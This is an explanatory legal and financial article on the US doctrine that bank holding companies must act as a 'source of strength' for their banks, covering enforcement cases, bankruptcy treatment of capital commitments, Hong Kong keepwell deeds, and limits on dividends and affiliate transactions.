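A company can ask a federal appeals court to review a final order, but until the order is issued, section 8 bars every court from blocking the proceedings. A parent that thinks the Federal Reserve has no right to its money must finish the administrative case before a court will hear that argument. Meanwhile, it still needs the Federal Reserve's approval for any bank it wants to buy.

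The Federal Reserve first used this procedure to enforce the duty in early 1987, against Hawkeye Bancorp, a parent of several banks. It accused Hawkeye of an unsafe practice for refusing to put capital into a failing bank. The state's banking supervisor then closed the bank, and the Federal Reserve dropped the case. Levitin thinks the outcome shows a general weakness of the procedure, which is that an order is pointless once the bank has failed but may cause the failure if it comes earlier. Customers and trading partners are likely to take their money out when they learn that a regulator is trying to force a rescue.

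Supervisors can avoid some of this by negotiating an agreement. In January 2009, the parent of Colonial Bank in Alabama agreed with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the state's banking department to use its financial resources to ensure that the bank kept its capital commitments. The bank never made up its capital shortfall, and regulators closed it that August. The agreement set a goal for the parent but no sum or date, and a bankruptcy judge later found its wording too vague to enforce.

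Two of the agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, recently narrowed the ground most often associated with the duty by defining an unsafe or unsound practice in a regulation, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). According to a note by the law firm Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Unless it has already done damage, it must also be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the institution's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The older definition, from congressional debates in 1966, covered conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk.

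The new definition took effect on November 2, 2026, but the OCC (2026) stressed that it covers only institutions that the OCC and FDIC supervise, so it does not bind the Federal Reserve in a case against a parent. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), another law firm's note, adds that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance. A parent's refusal to rescue a failing bank could probably still meet the stricter test. But a regulator that must wait until serious harm is likely will tend to act later, which raises the risk of repeating the Hawkeye case.

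### The MCorp case

MCorp, a Texas company, owned 25 banks that were losing heavily on property and energy loans. In October 1988 the Federal Reserve served it with a notice of charges and, a week later, an amended one. The Federal Reserve wanted MCorp to adopt a capital plan that would use all of the company's available assets to recapitalise its undercapitalised banks.

Any money MCorp sent to its banks would have been out of reach of its own creditors. In March 1989 three of those creditors began bankruptcy proceedings against the company. The Comptroller declared 20 of its banks insolvent, leaving it with five, and appointed the FDIC as receiver to take over the failed banks and pay their creditors. The Federal Reserve continued to pursue its charges on behalf of the remaining five. It also accused MCorp of making two of the closed banks lend $63.7 million to another company in the group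 without the collateral the law requires. In June a federal district judge handling the bankruptcy ordered the Federal Reserve to halt both cases.

The Federal Reserve appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System* (1990), the court let the case about the loans proceed, because section 8 barred the injunction and the bankruptcy laws did not override that bar. But the court recognised an exception for an agency that clearly exceeds its authority, and concluded that the Federal Reserve had done so by trying to make MCorp pay money into its banks.

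The judges gave two main reasons. First, the Bank Holding Company Act let the Federal Reserve examine a company's finances only when the company applied for approval. For this they relied on the footnote in *First Lincolnwood*. Second, the Federal Reserve's general power to issue regulations under the Act did not extend beyond the Act's boundaries, as the Supreme Court had held in 1986.

Second, the judges did not accept that withholding money was an unsafe or unsound practice. They thought it could hardly be prudent for MCorp to ignore its status as a separate company and waste its assets on its banks, breaching its duty to its shareholders. They also noted that Congress had regulated dealings between banks and their affiliates in detail without mentioning capital payments from parent to bank.

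The argument from Congress's silence was strong in 1990, but the argument about prudence is weaker. The definition of an unsafe practice that the court quoted includes a "lack of action", and it covers loss to the agencies that insure deposits as well as to the institution and its shareholders. A parent can act prudently for its own shareholders by letting a bank fail, yet expose the insurance fund to such a loss. The judges considered only the parent's side, although the test they applied required them to accept any reasonable reading by the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2024, so the Federal Reserve could expect less deference if it argued the point again.

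In a footnote, the Fifth Circuit suggested that the Federal Reserve might be able to get the same result by requiring a parent, as a condition of approving an application, to agree to keep its banks financially sound to some degree. The regulator of savings and loan associations had long imposed such conditions, and the court had upheld the practice in 1981. The California judgment of 2004 rested on conditions of this kind, but in the Fifth Circuit case the Federal Reserve was trying to enforce a general rule against a company that had apparently made no such promise.

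The Federal Reserve took the case to the US Supreme Court, where the Justice Department argued for it. The department defended the Federal Reserve's authority under the enforcement statute and under a 1983 law on international lending that deals with banks' capital. It also had to answer the objection that a regulator should not be able to bring back shareholders' liability for failed banks if Congress had deliberately abolished it. The department replied that the repeal had no bearing on the rule's validity.

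In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the district court had no jurisdiction to interfere with the Federal Reserve's proceedings, including the charges over support, so it did not decide whether the Federal Reserve had the authority to require that support. In *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System*, a short ruling in April 1992, the Fifth Circuit then cancelled the injunction and dismissed the suit. Its earlier opinion on the Federal Reserve's authority lost its legal force, but no higher court had rejected the reasoning.

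MCorp could now have fought the charges to a final order and then appealed. Instead, Levitin reports, it put more capital into its remaining banks, and the Federal Reserve ended the proceedings only after that, in June 1992. The Federal Reserve had obtained some capital for the banks without proving that MCorp owed it. Three years later, Havard still considered the rule "arguably beyond the statutory authority" of the Federal Reserve.

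### What Congress enacted in 2010

Congress put the duty into a statute in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Under the US Code's *Source of strength* (2020), the federal banking agency responsible for a bank's parent "shall require" the parent to serve as a source of financial strength for the bank. The duty also applies to parents of savings institutions.

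A second paragraph of the 2010 provision covers any other company that controls an insured bank. It is aimed mainly at the owners of industrial banks, which are state-chartered lenders that a manufacturer or retailer can own without becoming a bank holding company. BMW and Target have each owned one. The paragraph plainly applies to these owners, although Levitin maintains that the 2010 provision does not. The bank's own regulator enforces it and can demand reports under oath on whether the owner is able to comply. Since 2021 the FDIC has also required any company that acquires or sets up an industrial bank to agree in writing to keep the bank's capital and liquidity at a level the FDIC considers appropriate.

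Congress defined "source of financial strength" as the "ability" of a company to provide financial assistance to its bank if the bank is in financial distress. Read literally, this requires a parent to have money but not to hand it over. Levitin takes the wording seriously because Congress could easily have made parents liable for any shortfall and did not. He also doubts that the duty continues after the bank fails. An insolvent bank in receivership may be past "distress", in which case the FDIC would have no claim on the parent when it needed one.

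Other parts of the statute suggest that the duty does include paying. The sworn reports are supposed to help the regulator with "enforcing the compliance" of the owner, and a duty merely to be solvent would leave little to enforce when the bank got into trouble. A paragraph Congress added in 2015 is stronger evidence. It extends to insurance companies that own banks an earlier law that lets a state insurance regulator block a payment to a bank if the payment would seriously weaken the insurer. For that purpose, requiring an insurer to serve as a source of strength counts as requiring it to "provide funds or other assets" to the bank. Congress would have had no reason to give insurance regulators this protection if it thought the duty could never lead to a payment. But the paragraph settles the meaning only for insurers, and a parent's lawyer could reply that Congress had to state that the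 two are equivalent there because they are not equivalent elsewhere.

The agencies could have resolved the question by issuing the joint final rules that the statute required within a year of a transfer of powers in July 2011, but they missed the deadline. In August 2017, according to the FDIC's *Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2017), the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were developing a joint proposal. By the spring of 2023 the project was on a list of long-term plans, and there was still no rule when Levitin published his article in 2024. The FDIC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, issued after October 2025, does not include the rule among its key rules for the coming year, most of which would ease existing requirements. The agencies appear to have neither proposed nor issued a rule by late 2026, more than 14 years after the deadline.

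The 1984 regulation is still in force with its original wording. It does not provide for a guarantee, set an amount, or specify who can enforce it. The question of who can enforce it matters most after a bank fails. An operating bank will not sue the parent that controls it, but an FDIC receiver takes over the bank's legal rights. Levitin points out that if the bank has no right to its parent's support, the receiver has none either, and only the Federal Reserve can act.

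The Federal Reserve has mentioned the duty in other rules. Parents with at least $100 billion in assets must submit capital plans that discuss, among other things, how they will serve as a source of strength. Levitin dismisses these discussions as bland descriptions. The plans do not commit a parent to do what it describes.

### Whether parents comply

Levitin concludes that the doctrine is "at best, aspirational" and "at worst, disingenuous". His main evidence is that after the three largest bank failures of the 2008 crisis, the FDIC claimed large sums from the bankrupt parents but recovered little or nothing based on the duty. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC did not mention the duty in its dispute with the bank's parent. Levitin discloses that an investor in that parent's debt had hired him as a consultant. Such investors benefit if the duty creates no debt to the FDIC,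 but his proposal for the future would make them worse off, and his account of the earlier cases rests on court records.

Those cases are a poor test of whether the duty affects a parent's behaviour, however, because all three parents were bankrupt and the FDIC was competing with their other creditors for what was left. When a parent keeps its bank alive, there is no court record. Levitin observes that the doctrine "seems to have more bite before a bank fails than after", and his article contains some of the evidence. MCorp contributed capital to end its case. Federal regulators also pressed the parent of the Bank of New England to put about $500 million into the bank before it failed. The parent's bankruptcy trustee sued to recover the money and settled for $140 million, which suggests that the FDIC kept about $360 million.

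FedFin, a firm that analyses financial regulation, takes the opposite view to Levitin's. It describes source of strength as a de facto requirement that parents' boards have long accepted, though it remains controversial and legally uncertain. The Federal Reserve has relied on much the same expectation. When it wrote rules in 2017 for the parents of the largest banks, it said it was assuming they would recapitalise their subsidiaries in a crisis, but it did not require them to.

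It is hard to tell how much of this compliance is due to the duty. In many groups the bank is the main business and its failure would ruin the parent, so the directors would try to save it anyway. The duty makes a difference when the parent owns other valuable businesses and the rescue would cost more than the bank is worth, as in the first section's example. Such a parent has the best reason to refuse, and after MCorp it would know that no court has ever ordered a parent to pay. It would also know that refusing means getting through a hearing without losing the regulator's goodwill.

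Levitin's word "aspirational" accurately describes the duty when the FDIC is trying to collect from a bankrupt parent. When the parent is still in business, the duty gives supervisors a reason to insist on support and a procedure that is expensive to resist. But the duty has to work quickly, and it works best on companies that expect to need the Federal Reserve's approval again.

### Levitin's proposal for a guarantee

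Levitin wants Congress or the regulators to make every bank's parent guarantee the bank's debts. The guarantee would cover deposits and also debts such as those from derivatives trading, so that the parent has a reason to restrain all the bank's risky business. The parent's shareholders would still lose no more than they had invested.

Most of the effect would fall on people who lend to the parent. Suppose a parent has businesses worth 20 besides its bank and owes its bondholders 15. The bank fails with assets 10 short of its debts. The table shows how the 20 would be divided under present law, under a guarantee that ranks equally with the bonds, and under one that is paid first.

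| Paid to | No guarantee | Guarantee ranks equally with bonds | Guarantee is paid first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's bondholders | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Bank's creditors | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Parent's shareholders | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Levitin is inconsistent about the last two columns, writing at one point that the bank's creditors would come first and at another that they would share equally with the bondholders. In either case the bondholders would lose part of their money when the bank failed, so they would charge more to lend to the parent of a risky bank. Supervisors could also learn from that price. For larger groups, investors trade contracts that insure the parent's bonds against default, and a rise in the price of these contracts could alert a regulator before its own examiners noticed a problem.

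Levitin expects this pricing to separate good corporate groups from bad ones, which he thinks regulators lack the expertise to do. Some parents use a bank as a source of cheap loans for their other businesses. Others help the bank. In 2016, for example, Goldman Sachs bought an online deposit business with about $16 billion in deposits, then used its reputation to increase them to more than $50 billion. Levitin argues that a guarantee would raise borrowing costs only for the harmful groups.

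This claim is hard to reconcile with his concession that a guarantee would raise the cost of capital for banks with parents generally. The parent's bondholders would be exposed to all of the bank's losses, whatever their cause. A bank with a bad mortgage book and no troublesome affiliates would still make its parent's bonds riskier. The higher cost of capital would therefore reflect the bank's overall risk, which may be desirable but does not identify harmful affiliates.

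Levitin answers the objection about cost by arguing that a parent brings most banks other advantages, such as time to integrate a newly acquired bank's computer systems, and that parents make it possible to take larger risks at the public's expense. These points justify some extra cost, but that cost gives banks a reason to do without a parent. To prevent this, he proposes in his conclusion that every bank should have one. Even then, a guarantee is worth only what the guarantor owns. Many parents are shells that investors set up to borrow money to buy a bank. They own little except the bank's shares, which are worthless once the bank fails.

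A version of his system already applies to the eight largest of about 3,500 US banking groups. Under the 2017 rules, their parents must have long-term debt equal to at least 6 per cent of the group's assets, weighted by risk, and this debt plus shareholders' money must equal at least 18 per cent. If a subsidiary suffers heavy losses, the parent alone is meant to go through bankruptcy or a similar process. Its lenders would receive shares in place of their debt, and the parent would use the resources this frees to recapitalise the subsidiary. Levitin considers the arrangement close to a guarantee, although the rules do not compel the parent to pass the money down. Two critics he cites, Stephen Lubben and Arthur Wilmarth, argue that such debt ends up with poorly informed investors in mutual funds and pension funds, who are unlikely to discipline a bank much.

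Other scholars have suggested narrower forms of liability. Howell Jackson proposed a guarantee capped at a fraction of the bank's liabilities or its required capital, which would let a parent's lenders estimate the most they could lose. Eric Gouvin would make a parent liable only to the extent that the bank had failed in its duties to people other than its shareholders. In 1991 Congress provided for parents to guarantee the recovery plans of undercapitalised banks up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets, but a parent can decline and let the regulators close the bank.

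## Guarantees and support agreements when the parent goes bankrupt

A specific promise of support removes much of the doubt about the Federal Reserve's general support duty, because it states which company is bound and usually the level of capital that company must maintain. US regulators obtain these promises when a company wants to buy a bank, and again when a bank runs short of capital. The parent often goes bankrupt soon after its bank fails, so the promise has to withstand challenges from the parent's other creditors.

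### The guarantee behind a restoration plan

A bank is undercapitalised when it misses the required minimum on any measure of capital that its regulator uses. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, it must then file a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. The regulator may accept the plan only if every company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will comply with it. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, during each of four consecutive quarters.

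A parent may refuse to give the guarantee. The bank then has no acceptable plan, and the regulator must take at least one of several harsher steps, such as making the bank sell new shares, removing its directors, requiring the Federal Reserve's consent before the parent pays its own dividends, or ordering the parent to sell the bank. The bank may end up in receivership, but the parent loses only its investment. Levitin notes that a parent with several banks has less freedom to refuse, because each insured bank in a group must cover the FDIC's losses on the others. Letting one bank fail can therefore cause the others to fail.

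Congress capped what a parent can owe under the guarantee:

**Maximum liability = the lesser of the capital shortfall and 5% of the bank's total assets**

The parent owes the amount the bank needs to meet all its capital standards, up to 5% of the bank's assets. The law measures the assets when the bank becomes undercapitalised, but measures the shortfall later, when the bank fails to comply with its plan. If the bank has assets of $10 billion at the first date and a shortfall of $700 million at the second, the parent owes $500 million. If the shortfall were $300 million, the parent would owe $300 million.

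The cap came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. *Dangerous Defects in Resolution Planning for Global Systemically Important Banks*, by Mayer, a partner at the law firm Kramer Levin, explains that the regulators of savings institutions had demanded unlimited promises, which scared off buyers when the regulators needed them. The regulators began to accept limits on amount and duration, and Congress then did the same. A parent that knows the most it can lose is more likely to sign, provided it thinks the restored bank will be worth more than the guarantee costs.

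However, nobody asks the parent for the guarantee until a regulator has found the bank undercapitalised and the bank has drawn up a plan, which Mayer says takes months. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until the day regulators seized it in March 2023, so its parent never had to decide whether to sign a guarantee.

### What the Bankruptcy Code does with the promise

A bankrupt US company can usually choose between chapter 11 and chapter 7. In chapter 11, its managers normally stay in control while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets. In chapter 7, an independent trustee takes over and liquidates it. In either case, the company or its trustee can normally reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. The other party then has an ordinary claim for damages, which ranks equally with the company's bonds and unpaid bills.

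Parents used this power to escape their promises to bank regulators, so Congress added two provisions in 1990. In chapter 11, section 365(o) treats the parent as having accepted any commitment to a federal bank regulator to maintain an insured bank's capital, and requires the parent to "immediately cure any deficit". Section 507(a)(9) ranks the regulator's claim ninth among the debts paid before ordinary creditors, behind the costs of the bankruptcy case and most taxes.

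Suppose a parent has assets of 100. It owes 10 in bankruptcy costs, 10 in taxes, 60 under a capital commitment and 100 to bondholders. Before 1990, if the parent rejected the commitment, the regulator and the bondholders shared the 80 left after costs and taxes, and each recovered half of what it was owed.

| Paid to | Commitment rejected, before 1990 | Chapter 7, with ninth priority |
|---|---|---|
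| Bankruptcy costs | 10 | 10 |
| Taxes | 10 | 10 |
| Bank regulator's claim | 30 | 60 |
| Bondholders | 50 | 20 |

Chapter 11 is better still for the regulator, because the parent must pay the cure before anything else. If the parent had only 70, it would have to hand over 60 at the start, leaving 10 for costs and taxes of 20. In chapter 7, the 20 in costs and taxes would be paid first, and the regulator would get 50.

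Firstcorp, a North Carolina company, argued that requiring an immediate cure let the regulator be paid ahead of other creditors. The federal appeals court for the region, the Fourth Circuit, rejected the argument in *In re Firstcorp, Incorporated* (1992). The judges treated the cure as a condition of using chapter 11 rather than as a claim to be ranked with the others. A parent that cannot pay has to use chapter 7. Levitin points out that managers prefer chapter 11 even when they intend to sell everything, so the threat of losing control in chapter 7 gives them some reason to find the money.

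If the case converts to chapter 7, the regulator is no longer first in line for payment. Levitin reports that in *Imperial Credit* (2008) another federal appeals court held that the claim stays ninth in priority after conversion and does not move up to rank with the costs of the case. If those costs and taxes use up the parent's assets, the regulator gets nothing.

### What made a promise binding

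Both sections apply only if the parent made an actual commitment, and Levitin concludes that they do not turn the general support duty into one. Courts have therefore had to examine what each parent promised and to whom.

| Case | What the regulator relied on | Was it a capital commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| *Firstcorp* (1992) | A condition of approval on keeping up the bank's net worth | Yes |
| *Overland Park* (2001) | A signed statement that the parent would keep up the bank's net worth | Yes, but other defences remained |
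| *Colonial BancGroup* (2010) | An agreement to use the parent's resources to help the bank meet its own undertakings | No |
| *AmTrust* (2012) | Capital requirements addressed to the parent's board | No |

Firstcorp bought a savings institution in Raleigh in 1985. The approval required that the institution's net worth "shall be maintained" at a set level for as long as Firstcorp controlled it, with more equity "where necessary". Property loans went bad, and the shortfall in net worth grew from about $6 million in March 1990 to $45 million by the end of September. On November 30 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then regulated savings institutions, ordered Firstcorp to hand over assets. Firstcorp filed for chapter 11 on December 5, and two days later the regulator closed the institution.

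Firstcorp argued that the condition did not say who had to maintain the net worth. The Fourth Circuit agreed that the drafting was poor, but thought it could only mean Firstcorp. The institution could not put capital into itself, and another condition already restricted its dividends, so reading this one as a dividend limit would have made it redundant. The California Commission defended its reading of "capital" with the same kind of argument. Firstcorp had also asked the regulator in January 1990 to excuse it temporarily from the obligation, which made the obligation hard to deny later.

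It also argued that capital was no use to an institution that had already closed. The judges replied that capital exists to protect the deposit insurance system, and that it reduces the cost of a failure even afterwards. According to American Banker's *Court Blocks Firstcorp on Bankruptcy Move*, the regulator was fighting five to ten similar bankruptcy filings at the time.

The promise in the Tenth Circuit's *In re Overland Park Financial Corporation* (2001) was less formal. When Overland Park Financial bought a Kansas savings institution in 1979, its president signed a one-paragraph statement that the company would keep the institution's net worth at the required level and add equity if necessary. By the time the institution went into receivership in 1992, its net worth was $4,073,000 below that level. A bankruptcy judge found that the statement was not an enforceable contract, partly because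 the company had received nothing in return and partly because the promise was open-ended. Havard had written in 1995 that such promises were often too broad and vague to enforce.

The Tenth Circuit held that the promise did not have to be a contract, because Congress had written "any commitment" and the dictionary meaning of "commitment" includes a pledge. The company could not have bought the institution without signing, and it had then run it for 13 years. More than ten years after the first warning, the company had still paid nothing, but the judges sent the case back so that the bankruptcy court could hear its other defences, including that the promise had ended when the regulator seized the institution and that a change in the accounting rules had helped to cause the shortfall.

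The parent's 2009 agreement in *Colonial BancGroup* was vaguely worded, and the bankruptcy judge also found that the parent had made its promise to the wrong regulators. The 1990 law had listed the Federal Reserve by name, but a supposedly technical amendment in 1994 replaced the list with a phrase defined as the bank's own regulator. For Colonial Bank that was the FDIC, and the parent had made its promise to the Federal Reserve and the state. Levitin considers this a mistake, since nothing suggests that Congress meant to exclude the Federal Reserve. The judge added that nobody could cure a deficit at a bank that no longer operated, which is hard to reconcile with the Fourth Circuit's account of what capital is for. The parties settled while an appeal was pending.

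In *AmTrust*, the FDIC, as receiver of the failed AmTrust Bank, sought payment under section 365(o), as Judge Maloney recounted in the appeal court's opinion. Mayer explains that the FDIC lost because the regulator had directed the parent's board, not the parent itself, to raise the bank's capital. The difference matters because a board can comply by trying, whereas a company that has promised a result is in breach if it doesn't achieve it.

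Levitin concludes from these defeats that individually negotiated promises are too unreliable, which is part of his case for a general guarantee. Mayer thinks the agencies simply drafted badly and that some have since improved. In 2013 the Comptroller of the Currency approved GE Capital's purchase of a bank on terms that required it to supply capital or liquidity within 10 days of a request, even after a receiver took over. In 2020 the FDIC obtained more from the payments company Square:

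- cash contributions to keep its bank well capitalised
- a credit line of at least 10 per cent of the bank's assets
- a $50 million deposit in the bank's name at an unaffiliated bank
- an acknowledgement that section 365(o) applied

The deposit is probably the most useful item, because the bank already has the money when the parent fails and nobody has to litigate what the parent meant. According to Mayer, the Federal Reserve has changed less. On the day regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, the Fed offered the parent a draft that was not binding, was addressed to the board, and left out the FDIC.

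### Support agreements at globally important banks

Regulators class eight US banking groups as global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. No rule makes their parents pass money down to a subsidiary in a crisis, so the groups have signed support agreements. Typically the parent moves cash, securities and loans to a separate funding company, which pledges them as security for its promise to support the group's main subsidiaries. Because the parent makes the transfer while solvent, its creditors would have trouble reversing it later.

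Mayer accepts that last point but finds the agreements weak in other ways. The groups do not publish them, and public information suggests that a group can amend its agreement without asking regulators first. The agencies' guidance is only that groups should tell them about changes. He also doubts that the funding companies hold many assets they could sell. At the end of 2023, JPMorgan Chase reported about $571 billion of securities for the whole group and about the same for its bank alone, which leaves almost nothing for the funding company. At Wells Fargo the difference was about $7 billion, compared with more than $1.1 trillion of risk-weighted assets at the bank.

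These are inferences from public accounts, and the regulators see confidential material that Mayer does not. But in their own 2019 guidance, they called the agreements untested and an imperfect substitute for resources already placed in the subsidiary. Cancelling a funding company's loans to the bank can still help by raising the bank's capital, but it brings in no cash, which a bank facing a run needs.

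### What the FDIC recovered after 2008

The FDIC had little to support its claims against the parents of the three largest banks that failed in the 2008 crisis. The figures here come from Levitin's search of the court records.

| Bank | What the FDIC claimed from the parent | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| IndyMac | Over $5 billion | About $5.6 million, on an allowed claim of $58.4 million |
| Washington Mutual | No total stated; over $4 billion for tax items alone | $843.9 million from tax refunds |
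| Colonial | $1 billion | About $263 million in tax refunds and insurance proceeds |

In the IndyMac case, the FDIC had no specific agreement to enforce, so it relied on a general obligation to maintain capital, alongside claims over dividends, mismanagement and a tax refund. It argued that its whole $5 billion claim had ninth priority, which would have left nothing for the parent's ordinary creditors. After years of litigation, mostly about the refund, it settled for an ordinary claim of $58.4 million. The parent could pay only about a tenth of that, so the FDIC received roughly 0.1 per cent of its original claim.

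The larger sums in the other two cases came from disputes over who owned tax refunds and insurance money. In Washington Mutual, the parent's duty to maintain capital took up three of the 57 paragraphs in the FDIC's claim, and Levitin found no sign that either side argued about it. The results are therefore little evidence of how a well-drafted commitment would have fared, but they do show that the FDIC expected little from the general duty once it had to prove a debt.

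### Taking back support already paid

When a parent goes bankrupt after supporting a subsidiary, its trustee can ask a court to reverse the payment as a voidable transfer if the parent was insolvent at the time and received too little in return. Rescues often meet both conditions. If a bank's liabilities exceed its assets by 6 and its parent puts in 5, the parent's shares in the bank are still worthless, and the parent's creditors have lost 5.

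The trustee of the Bank of New England's parent made this argument in the suit that recovered $140 million of the parent's roughly $500 million rescue payment. Paying a genuine debt normally counts as receiving fair value, because it reduces what the company owes, so the case depended partly on whether the parent had been obliged to pay. According to Mayer, a federal judge ruled in 1993 that the Federal Reserve's order had created no obligation because it specified neither an amount nor any assets. If an order is too vague for a regulator to collect money under it, the regulator may therefore also have to return money the parent has already paid. In 1999 Congress barred many suits of this kind against federal banking agencies where the bank was undercapitalised and had been directed in writing to raise capital.

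Trustees have also sued the people who made the payment. In *Levin v. Miller* (2018), which Mayer describes, a parent had passed a tax refund to its bank under pressure from regulators, and both companies later failed. The trustee sued former officers, arguing that a better-informed board would have filed for bankruptcy sooner and kept the refund. The trial judge agreed that the Federal Reserve's regulation had not compelled the payment, but held that the board could take the regulation into account. The officers won on appeal on a different ground. Directors who support a bank therefore have some protection, even if it is unclear whether they were required to support it.

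### Keepwell deeds

Companies make similar promises to private lenders. In a keepwell deed, a parent undertakes to keep a subsidiary solvent and able to pay its debts, but does not guarantee those debts. Chinese groups have used the deeds when borrowing abroad. Jones Day's *Hong Kong's Highest Court Issues Ruling on Keepwell Deeds* (2025) traces the deeds to restrictions on guarantees by mainland parents, which since June 2014 have had to register any guarantee of an offshore subsidiary's debt.

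Peking University Founder Group, a mainland conglomerate, signed keepwell deeds for bonds of US$1.7 billion that two offshore subsidiaries issued in 2017 and 2018. Two other subsidiaries, both in Hong Kong, guaranteed the bonds. The Hong Kong Department of Justice (2026) summarises the parent's two main promises to these four companies, which were to keep each one's net worth at US$1 or more and to provide enough liquidity for each to meet its payments on the bonds. Both promises were subject to any regulatory approvals the parent needed. A Beijing court put the parent into reorganisation in February 2020, and the bonds defaulted that April. The four subsidiaries sued so that they could claim in the parent's reorganisation.

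The first judge ruled in May 2023 that the deeds were binding contracts, though not guarantees, as Kirkland & Ellis' *Landmark Hong Kong High Court Decision on Enforceability of Keepwell Deeds* (2023) reports. He still dismissed three of the four claims because he thought the parent could not have obtained approval to send the money once its reorganisation had begun. In May 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed about the approvals and, according to BNN Bloomberg's *HK Appeal Court Overturns Peking Founder Keepwell Bond Rulings*, made the parent liable for about $1.7 billion.

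In *Peking University Founder Group Company Limited v. Nuoxi Capital Limited*, decided on March 19, 2025, the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal reduced the damages to a nominal amount. The parent had broken its promise to keep the subsidiary liquid, but the deeds allowed it to keep that promise by lending. Suppose a subsidiary owes bondholders 100 and has no cash. If its parent lends it 100, it can pay the bondholders, but it then owes the parent 100. Its total debt is the same with or without the loan, so the broken promise caused the subsidiary no loss. The bondholders lost money, but they were not the ones suing.

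US bank regulators would not face this problem under section 365(o), which makes the parent carry out its promise regardless of what anyone lost. The wording of the older US promises also helps, because Firstcorp and Overland Park had both promised to add equity, and a loan would not have met that promise.

The net worth promise in the Hong Kong deeds was closer to those. The first judge found that one guarantor subsidiary had a negative net worth of 1.15 million yuan at the end of 2019, before the reorganisation, and held the parent liable for that amount. Latham & Watkins' *All's Well That Ends Well for Keepwell Providers* (2025) notes that nobody challenged this finding on appeal, and suggests that liquidators who can prove a large negative net worth could recover a large sum. The other three companies had not proved one. They also had not claimed for losses caused by their own liquidation,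 and the final court left open whether such a claim could succeed.

The court said the bondholders could sue through their trustee, which did so on April 11, 2025, for everything due under the bonds. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal issued a further, shorter ruling in the subsidiaries' case in June 2025. The Department of Justice's account of the case, published a year later, still lists nominal damages as the outcome.

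## Limits on dividends and loans from the subsidiary to its parent

A regulator can stop a subsidiary from paying its parent more easily than it can make the parent pay the subsidiary, because it already supervises the subsidiary and acts before the money leaves. A parent that disagrees has to bring the challenge itself, and the money stays in the subsidiary in the meantime.

Two neighbouring provisions in the U.S. Code show the difference between a duty to add capital and a limit on paying it out. Under the first, a national bank (one with a federal charter) that has lost part of its capital stock must collect the shortfall from its shareholders within three months of a notice from the Comptroller of the Currency. If a shareholder will not pay, the directors must sell enough of that shareholder's shares at public auction to cover the amount. Shares in such a bank may be worth almost nothing,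 so a parent may lose little by refusing. The second forbids a national bank to pay out any of its capital while it is in business, and the bank can comply by not making the payment.

A ban on payments to the parent protects only the money still in the subsidiary, so it has to start before too much has left. California told its utilities to set dividends as though they had no parent, which gave the state's utilities commission no figure to enforce. Other regulators have tied the ban to past profits, the subsidiary's capital, its credit rating or, in the English water industry, how well it serves its customers.

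### Dividend tests for US banks

A national bank may not pay a dividend larger than its undivided profits, which are the earnings it has built up and not yet paid out. If its losses equal or exceed those profits, it may pay nothing. The U.S. Code adds a limit for each year:

**Largest dividend without approval = this year's net income + net income retained from the previous two years − required transfers**

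The required transfers are sums that the Comptroller makes the bank set aside, plus any money the bank must put into a fund to retire preferred stock. The bank needs the Comptroller's approval to pay dividends above the limit.

Suppose a bank earned $90 million two years ago and paid out $60 million, then earned $80 million last year and paid out $70 million, retaining $40 million in all. If it earns $100 million this year and has no required transfers, it can pay its parent $140 million without asking for approval. If its undivided profits are only $120 million, that is the most it can pay as a dividend, even with the Comptroller's approval. To pay more, it would have to reduce its capital, which takes a two-thirds shareholder vote and the Comptroller's approval. A parent that owns every share controls the vote, so the Comptroller's approval is the only real check. Federal law also bars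 any insured bank from paying a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

These tests are easy to apply, but they rely on past results. A bank can pay a large dividend out of profits from two good years even if its prospects have just collapsed. Reported income may also omit a fall in the market value of bonds that the bank plans to keep, as Silicon Valley Bank's did when it paid its parent a dividend in 2022.

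### Loans and other dealings with affiliates

If the law limited only dividends, a bank could lend its parent the money instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024) traces the first federal restrictions on dealings between banks and their affiliates to 1933. These restrictions are meant to protect the bank from its affiliates' risks and to stop it from subsidising them with the cheap funding it gets through deposit insurance and central bank loans.

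The current rules are sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act, which apply to all insured banks. The Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* (2002) fills in the details. Section 23A limits what it calls covered transactions. A bank enters into one when it lends to an affiliate, guarantees an affiliate's debts, buys an affiliate's securities or assets, or accepts an affiliate's securities as collateral for a loan to anyone. There are two limits:

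**Covered transactions with any one affiliate ≤ 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus**

**Covered transactions with all affiliates together ≤ 20% of the bank's capital stock and surplus**

"Capital stock and surplus" includes more than the owners' money. It consists mainly of the bank's tier 1 and tier 2 capital, the two classes that regulators count, and tier 2 includes some long-term debt. The bank also adds any allowance for loan losses not already counted in tier 2.

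A bank with $1 billion of capital stock and surplus can therefore have up to $100 million of covered transactions with its parent and up to $200 million with the whole group. The table follows such a bank through three deals.

| Deal | Amount that counts | Total with that affiliate | Total with all affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a $70 million credit line for the parent, which draws $20 million | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million |
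| Guarantees $30 million of the parent's bonds | $30 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Buys $60 million of loans from a leasing affiliate | $60 million | $60 million | $160 million |

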